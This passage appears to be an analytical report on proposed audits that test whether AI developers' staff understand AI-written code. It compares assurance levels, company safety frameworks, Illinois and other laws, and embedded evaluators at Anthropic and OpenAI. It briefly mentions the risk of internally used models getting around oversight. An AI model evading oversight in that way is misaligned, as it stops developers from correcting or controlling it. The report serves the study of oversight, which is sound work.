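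A failed audit could cost a company far more than the audit itself, because it delays a release while competitors carry on. A company that adopted these audits voluntarily would be most tempted to weaken them when auditors found something serious. A legal requirement for all leading developers would reduce that temptation, and Bodkin and colleagues favour introducing one after a successful pilot.

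Short notice, follow-up questions and auditors' access to old records make cheating harder. But even if individuals are protected from discipline, an engineer whose answers could delay the whole team's release will feel pressure to pass. A company could also appoint someone to study each contribution mainly in order to answer the auditors. Auditors may disregard a person who had no part in the work, so the company would give this person a small part. Having someone who understands the work is better than having no one, but that person might have no say in whether to release it.

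It is also unclear whether auditors can distinguish staff who understand the work from staff who only sound as if they do. Bodkin and colleagues plan to measure how often two auditors agree, but they concede that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that staff understood everything or that the audit didn't work. One way to test the auditors would be to include some sham teams of capable engineers who had no part in the work but had two days to study it. This would be a seeded-error test for the auditors, who should fail most of these teams.

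The hardest objection to answer is that people may not need to understand the code if software checks it better. Automated checks already outperform people at some tasks, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has proved that AI review is adequate, and that the software controlling AI agents is also code that people must understand. A good automated reviewer might well have detected the median rule in the invented example. But to identify the rule as a mistake, it would have needed a reliable account of what the team wanted, and the team's leader believed the software already did something else.

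This reply justifies caution, but it doesn't show that comprehension audits make AI safer. Researchers could test that by comparing how many serious faults later emerged in contributions that passed the audit and in those that failed. If there were no difference, the safety argument would be much weaker, though some people would still want the audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Someone who holds that view because they think people should control the process may regard uninformed approval as worthless, even if the software works well.

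### What other audits ask of staff

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At all four levels, auditors speak to staff, and they have more freedom to do so at the higher levels.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Whom the auditors question | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
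| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Staff in several departments, about how they make decisions in practice | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | Anyone relevant, with access to internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception |
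| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Staff at short notice, by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They did not consider the third and fourth feasible when they wrote. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems. They therefore know the work well but also stand to gain from more demand for it.

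Interviews at these levels serve a different purpose from a comprehension audit. An auditor at the second level might confirm that the right manager approved a release after the required tests, whereas a comprehension audit would test whether the people behind the release could explain what those tests measured. A company could do well on one and badly on the other. Staff may follow every procedure for software that none of them understands, or they may understand a serious flaw while their managers release the product anyway.

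Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor might examine the best-known public product and overlook a riskier model that only staff use. Comprehension audits could mislead in the same way, because ten teams could each explain their own component while nobody understands how the components interact.

Surveys of staff are a weaker substitute for either kind of audit. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated AI research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusions. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a separate poll of 130 employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as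 much with Claude as without any AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If staff misjudge how much AI helps them, they may also misjudge how well they understand its work, so auditors should test their understanding instead of asking them to rate it.

### What companies have promised

Companies' safety policies contain little about audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On internal audit, seven of the twelve scored zero (OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere), and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

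A zero means that the published policy doesn't promise internal audits of AI risk. The company may still carry them out, and a company with a high score may not keep its promises. But outsiders can't hold a company to a check it never announced. Scores for external audit were somewhat higher. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a roughly annual outside review, although the review would cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had written a risk assessment without judging its quality.

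Stelling and colleagues also looked at whether staff can safely raise concerns. Anthropic scored 90% for commitments that include anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework did not promise to protect those who used it. These protections matter because comprehension audits test only knowledge, one of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues identify. An engineer who can explain a dangerous flaw also needs to be able to report it and get someone to act. Auditors could check whether managers investigated past reports and whether any release changed as a result.

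### What laws and agreements require

Illinois passed the strictest state law in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start in January 2028.

Each year, the developer must hire an independent auditor to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law and to examine its internal controls and governance. It must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's findings, and give the report to the state. The auditor needs relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

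An Illinois auditor could examine staff understanding as part of a company's internal controls. The law also requires developers to assess the risk that models they use internally will get around oversight, and a company would probably struggle to do that well if its staff no longer understood the oversight software. But none of the listed duties requires the auditor to test anyone's knowledge, and a developer could reasonably object that such a test went beyond the law. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

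California and New York require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Outsiders will have to rely mostly on what companies say about their own practices.

At the federal level, companies made voluntary commitments in an accord they signed with the president in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those controls must achieve.

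Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

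| Arrangement | People, processes or models? |
|---|---|
| Comprehension audits (proposed) | People |
| Four assurance levels (proposed) | Models and processes; interviews with people serve as evidence about processes |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Mainly processes, including how the developer assesses its models |
| California and New York laws | No outside examination; companies disclose their processes and model assessments |
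| White House accord | Processes, judging by the planned standards for internal controls |
| METR at Anthropic | Models and processes, including how far AI speeds up research |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Probably mainly models, judging by the assessors' specialities |

Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluators includes testing human understanding. These evaluators are still the most likely people to try it, because they already have much of the access they would need. METR has published an assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research by October 2026. A natural next step would be to test whether staff could still explain that research.

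### Who should do the auditing?

Government auditors don't depend on a developer's fees, and a legislature can give them the power to demand documents and interviews. Their main weakness is that too few of them understand how companies train frontier models. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments, although they think government involvement would probably be necessary at the fourth level. A government may also have interests of its own. The US defence department buys AI models and has fought Anthropic over the limits on their use, so some developers would doubt its neutrality.

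Private auditors can recruit specialists and move faster, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict ones. Bodkin and colleagues warn that an auditor may go easy on a company because it needs the fees, or because it needs the company to keep granting access for research. There are only a few leading developers, so losing one as a client could be disastrous for an auditor. Illinois prohibits financial interests between developers and their auditors but still lets the developer hire the auditor, and a stronger rule would have someone else choose.

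Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit listed companies in the United States. The think tank Fathom proposes that governments define the required outcomes and authorise private organisations to test for them. In Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), a report of a panel discussion, Fathom's Shana Mansbach argues that competition would lead these organisations to improve their tests. But competition could also lead them to make the tests easier, because their customers would be the companies that want to pass. It seems most promising to combine public and private roles, with private specialists carrying out the audits and a public body assigning them and checking a sample of their work.

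AI tools will have to do some of the auditing, because no human team could read everything the developers' AI systems now write. These tools can search millions of lines of code, track changes between audits and flag work that no person seems to have opened. Bodkin and colleagues allow auditors to use AI to find and study material, but hold them accountable for their conclusions. An auditor who questions engineers based on a model's summary has the same problem as engineers who never read the code. A tool built on the developer's own model is especially risky because it could miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

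A human auditor should read the most important parts of the code directly and decide what to ask next when an answer sounds rehearsed. AI might eventually grade staff's answers as well as people do. Researchers could test this by having both assess the same recorded meetings. A person would still have to decide whether a gap in the team's knowledge is serious enough to stop a release, and defend that decision to the company, the regulator and the public.
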